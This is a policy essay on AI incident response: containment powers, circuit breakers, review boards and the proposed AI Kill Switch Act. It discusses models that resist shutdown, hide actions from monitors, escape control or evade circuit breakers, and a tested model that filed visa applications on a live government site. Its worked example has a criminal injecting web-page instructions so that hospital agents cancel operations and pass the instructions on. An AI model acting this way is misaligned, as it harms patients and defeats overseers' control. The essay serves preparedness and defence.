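| Naming a lead | Lead their own repairs | Emergency agencies lead within the state | Split the lead for cyber incidents | AI Office supervises models; national authorities handle emergencies | Lead when a model fails without an attacker |
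| Sharing information | Members of the Frontier Model Forum share some risk information | New York can share widely; California and Illinois less so | Run a partnership on cyber defence | AI Office and national authorities | Connect every developer with the services that rely on it |
| Containment | Suspend a model, revoke access, roll back, limit compute | Sue; no power in the frontier acts to suspend a model | Limit their own use; export controls, on doubtful authority | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Stop several companies' models quickly under a clear law |
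| Keeping services running | Honour contracts; arrange backups | Support hospitals and other public services | Advise and assist | Banks must plan for suppliers' failures | Keep an earlier model ready for customers |
| Recovery | Repair the model; restore data | Help public bodies | Can release emergency cyber funds | Can require a developer to reduce risk | Certify that a suspended model is safe to use again |
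| Independent inquiry | Invite outsiders if they wish | Attorneys general can investigate | Review their own response | Can investigate developers | Investigate across companies and publish the causes |

### From the first warning to a named lead

Early in an incident, a developer sees only its own model's behaviour and a hospital sees only its own failures. A developer can also be slow to report what it knows. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them.

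Authorities may also disagree about whether an event must be reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face, but California officials said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

The White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but no statute requires them to. Shortly afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. A 2022 act will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the detailed rule was still pending in September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

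The closest thing to a national plan for the next steps is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security and easy to confuse with CAISI, maintains it. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision, sets out how it works:

1. A White House-led group of agencies agrees on a severity level. If they can't agree, the National Security Council decides.
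2. At level 3 or above, the incident counts as "significant", meaning likely to cause demonstrable harm to such things as national security, the economy or public health.
3. The agencies can then form a temporary coordination group. CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and FBI pursue the attackers, and the office of the director of national intelligence supplies intelligence.
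4. A private company that has suffered the attack leads its own repairs.

The government used these coordination groups to respond to two large hacks. As early as January 2019, Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used. CISA told agencies how to protect themselves on 13 December 2020, and the National Security Council activated a coordination group three days later, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The government formed another group in 2021 after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system.

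GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a study by Congress's audit office, found that a central forum had improved coordination among agencies and with companies. But agencies often shared information slowly, and some kept too few records to supply good evidence. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) announced that both groups would stand down in April 2021 because far more organisations had patched their systems and the number of victims had fallen. The groups seem to have been useful once somebody had noticed the attack, but they could do nothing about the nearly two years before that.

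The plan has further weaknesses for AI incidents. It is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government and covers only the cyber part of an emergency. If a model gave nurses wrong drug doses over a network that was working normally, that might not count as a cyber incident. CAISI, which knows most about testing frontier models, has no lead role. Public comment on the draft ended on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, but the agency does not appear to have issued a final version.

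The plan also needs people to run it. As of 20 November 2026, the United States had no national cyber director, and CISA had been without a confirmed head since January 2025 (Rosenzweig, 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). CISA is still recovering from major staff cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The White House task force could take charge instead, but it is still working out how the government should handle AI.

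### Stopping the harm

A developer can usually act fastest because it controls the servers. It can block one account or one ability, slow a model down, return customers to an earlier version, suspend the model or cut off its computing power. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example from February 2024, when Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people without withdrawing the whole product.

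Outsiders have much weaker tools. SB 1047's shutdown duty never became law, and June's export-control directive against Anthropic rested on doubtful authority. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to stop using a product, but it can't order a hospital to do so. Courts can sometimes help. In April 2021 a judge issued a warrant that let the FBI delete back doors hackers had left on hundreds of private Exchange servers, and a similar warrant might work against copies of a rogue agent.

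Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a clearer power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and to fine the developer for refusing. But the procedure suits weeks of investigation better than the first few hours of an emergency, and it doesn't cover an American hospital using the same model.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill that has not become law, would require large developers to be able to stop their models and suspend particular users. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to act if a model resisted a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from a monitor, escaped control, or behaved in an unintended way that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

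Under the bill, the secretary would have to consider whether to require companies to prepare graduated measures, including moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records and, where practicable, tell users how the order might affect them. If agencies had kept similar records before the SolarWinds hack, it would have been easier to investigate.

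But the bill is poorly suited to a weakness that several systems share. The secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", and can then give orders only to "the covered entity at issue". If criminals had exploited Birch's model and Alder's had the same flaw, the secretary could not use this power on Alder until an incident occurred there too. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing in a controlled environment, but this exclusion probably wouldn't protect a company whose agents had broken out of that environment.

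An order also takes time, and agents can do a lot of damage in a minute. Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem through circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, all American stock exchanges normally pause for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

These pauses have mostly worked in the United States. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time without a breakdown. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a separate five-second pause in one important futures contract was enough to steady prices. Pauses worked much worse in China in January 2016, with limits set at 5% and 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators abandoned the system after four trading days.

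Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic breakers for accidents, such as agents competing for resources faster than people can intervene. A breaker might pause all agents on a system when the number of outside connections suddenly jumps. He does not recommend relying on breakers against a model that is deliberately resisting control, because an intelligent adversary adapts and might learn to stay just below the limit that triggers them. Against such a model, he wants officials to authorise stronger measures one at a time and to remove the threat before relaxing any of them.

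Stock exchanges also have an advantage over AI companies because everyone can see the same index, whereas nobody has agreed on a number that shows how badly a group of AI agents is misbehaving.

### Keeping services running and recovering

The outage of 19 July 2024 shows how much damage remains after a company withdraws a faulty product. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner.

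CrowdStrike's faulty update hit fewer than 1% of Windows computers. It did so much damage because large companies used those computers to run important services. CrowdStrike had not released this kind of update to a few customers first. Doing so would probably have exposed the fault before it affected many computers. The company has since adopted staged releases. State frontier laws don't require staged releases for AI models, though a developer can promise them in its safety framework.

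A developer that runs its model on its own servers can return every customer to the old version without touching their computers, which could speed up that part of the recovery. But this would not restore files that an agent had deleted or reverse payments it had sent. Customers need their own records and a way to work without the model for a few days. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the faulty version.

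No authority decides when a suspended model may return to service. The lack of such an authority hardly mattered after the CrowdStrike outage, because everyone could see whether a computer started, but it would matter much more for a model that had hidden its behaviour. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would have a strong reason to declare the problem solved.

### Finding out what went wrong

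The Cyber Safety Review Board used to investigate serious cyber incidents. It began work in 2022 with members from government and industry, and was modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. It studied the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*. It publicly concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

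That was a useful result, especially as the board could not compel anyone to give evidence. But its members were easy to remove, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed them while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated at least nine American telecommunications companies. The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board* reports that four Democratic senators asked the administration to restore the board.

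The seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, the air traffic system, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency's classified network all had outages within six days. Hanson reports that the institutions were largely left to investigate themselves. The aviation regulator is working alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the sites under suspicion. These inquiries may well be honest, but nobody is responsible for comparing them.

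Two bills would bring in outside investigators. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill would create a board to review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bipartisan bill's broader scope seems better because investigators may not know at first whether a model, a router or a hacker caused an outage. Congress should also give any new board subpoena power and its members fixed terms.

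### Emergency plans written for AI

China has gone further than the United States in naming AI as a source of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance for companies that provide generative AI. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divides the work of handling them into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

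The researchers recommend that China also require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, which would help with prevention and monitoring. They suggest suspending access to dangerous models as part of the response, and holding inquiries that don't blame individuals, followed by regular exercises, as part of recovery.

They admit that safety frameworks do less for response and recovery, and may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Companies can also weaken their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. The Chinese rules are limited too, since they mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. The US government could still usefully copy the four severity levels, which would give companies and officials a common vocabulary before an emergency.

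*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, from Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), starts from what a government must be able to do. Planners take a varied set of scenarios and work out who would detect each one, which agency would be responsible for it and what legal powers that agency would need. They then look for capabilities that would help in many scenarios. The aim is to avoid Britain's mistake before COVID-19, when it prepared for an influenza pandemic and did not anticipate a virus that spread without symptoms.

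In a small trial, the researchers found existing institutions best prepared for AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks and worse prepared for loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. These results are suggestive at best, because the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, supplied most of the ratings itself and collected at most two per ability. The team also found that getting institutions to act and working with other countries helped under nearly every strategy it tried, a general finding that is more plausible than any particular score.

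Other proposals concern who should be in charge. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI and having it coordinate the national response, which would put people who understand the models in charge. But CISA has more experience with emergencies and better contacts with infrastructure operators. A sensible plan could have CISA run the response and CAISI diagnose the model. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, lists incident response among three capacities the federal government needs to build, along with spotting new risks and making policy quickly.

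Governments also need to practise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates them partly on whether they have a plan that covers AI, coordinate formally between agencies, have held exercises since 2024 and have dealt with real incidents. CISA held two AI exercises with companies in 2024. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that developers give officials the accident scenarios they have worked out for their own models, which would make later exercises more realistic.

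After an OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed how officials had escalated the problem and shared information. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also looks at the country's wider crisis arrangements. A similar American review would be useful even without a new board.

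### A worked example: thirty days

Suppose that by March 2027 Congress has passed none of the pending bills. Hospitals in America and Europe use booking agents built on Birch's model or Alder's. Both developers have signed the EU Code and made the same promises as the signatories of the White House accord. On Monday at 9 a.m., a criminal hides instructions in a web page that the agents read to check drug supplies. The agents start cancelling operations and passing the instructions to other hospitals' agents, at which point all four patterns are present.

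In the first hour, each hospital thinks its own system has failed. The accord commits Birch to monitoring its models after release, so it sees cancellations rise across dozens of customers. Alder has fewer customers in trouble and notices nothing. The state reporting deadlines probably haven't started, since nobody has been hurt.

By noon, Birch has stopped its agents from changing bookings but still lets them read patients' records. Hospitals go back to using telephones and paper. Birch warns Alder, which turns out to have the same weakness. No law requires Birch to give this warning, and no American official has clear authority to make Alder take the same precaution.

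That evening, a patient dies after an agent cancels an emergency operation. Birch's lawyers have to decide whether a model that obeyed a criminal was out of control. If it was, Birch must report the incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. The EU Code's two-day deadline for disrupted infrastructure probably applies as well. These rules bring in officials who might otherwise not hear about the incident, but they also make Birch write several reports on different timetables while it is still trying to stop the harm.

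**On the second day**, federal agencies agree that the incident is significant and form a coordination group. The FBI looks for the criminal and CISA advises hospitals. The group asks CAISI to test both models, and CAISI relies on the companies' cooperation to do so.

Federal, state and European demands could now conflict more seriously. If the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Birch's model, European hospitals would lose even the reduced service, and Birch might have to disable the model for Americans too, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Meanwhile, state emergency officials might be asking Birch to keep the service running, and the European Commission could want different restrictions.

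Birch has a repaired model on day four. If the repair counts as a substantial modification, state law requires Birch to publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. The federal early-access framework could add a further wait. Officials would surely want to waive that wait for an urgent repair, but the framework's terms are secret, so outsiders can't check whether officials are allowed to.

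By the thirtieth day, the hospitals are working normally. California may have received its first formal report 12 days after New York did. Birch owes the EU's AI Office an update. Federal officials must review the coordination group's work within 30 days, but that review covers the government's response. An attorney general could investigate Birch, but nobody has to compare the two models and publish an explanation of why both followed the criminal's instructions.

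### False alarms, antitrust and emergency power

False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose a real emergency happens on one day in 1,000, and the detector catches 99% of emergencies but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real. An automatic shutdown lasting a week would therefore do far more harm than good. A short pause on risky actions could still be worthwhile if people then decided whether to extend it.

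Switching off a model can hurt people, particularly if hospital staff have forgotten how to work without it. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for shutdowns makes leaders more willing to order them when necessary. Important services should keep a backup that uses a different model or none at all, and test it regularly. This costs money every year, and the backup may never be needed, so many companies won't do it unless a customer or regulator insists.

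Developers also worry that cooperating with competitors could break antitrust law. The risk is real if they agree on prices, divide up customers or jointly exclude a rival. It is much smaller if Birch tells Alder about a technical weakness and each company decides for itself what to do. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share some safety information.

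In 2015, Congress gave companies explicit antitrust protection for sharing information about cyber threats, but the law was temporary and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. A permanent exemption for sharing information about dangerous model failures would give companies one less reason to hesitate. It should not cover agreements about when to release products or whom to supply. Smaller developers should receive the same warnings as the largest ones.

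The objection about power is harder to answer, because the AI Kill Switch Act would let one department stop a model that millions of people use. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The company could go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for emergency orders, and disobeying one could cost $20 million a day.

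Foreign governments have reason to worry too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, a task the bill's title may have made harder.

Requiring several offices to agree before anyone acts would reduce the risk of abuse, but it could delay action during the hours when it is most useful. A better arrangement would let one official order a pause of a day or two and require a second agency to approve anything longer. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have courts promptly review emergency interventions. The government should give the court its evidence, in secret if necessary, and the order should lapse unless officials can justify renewing it.
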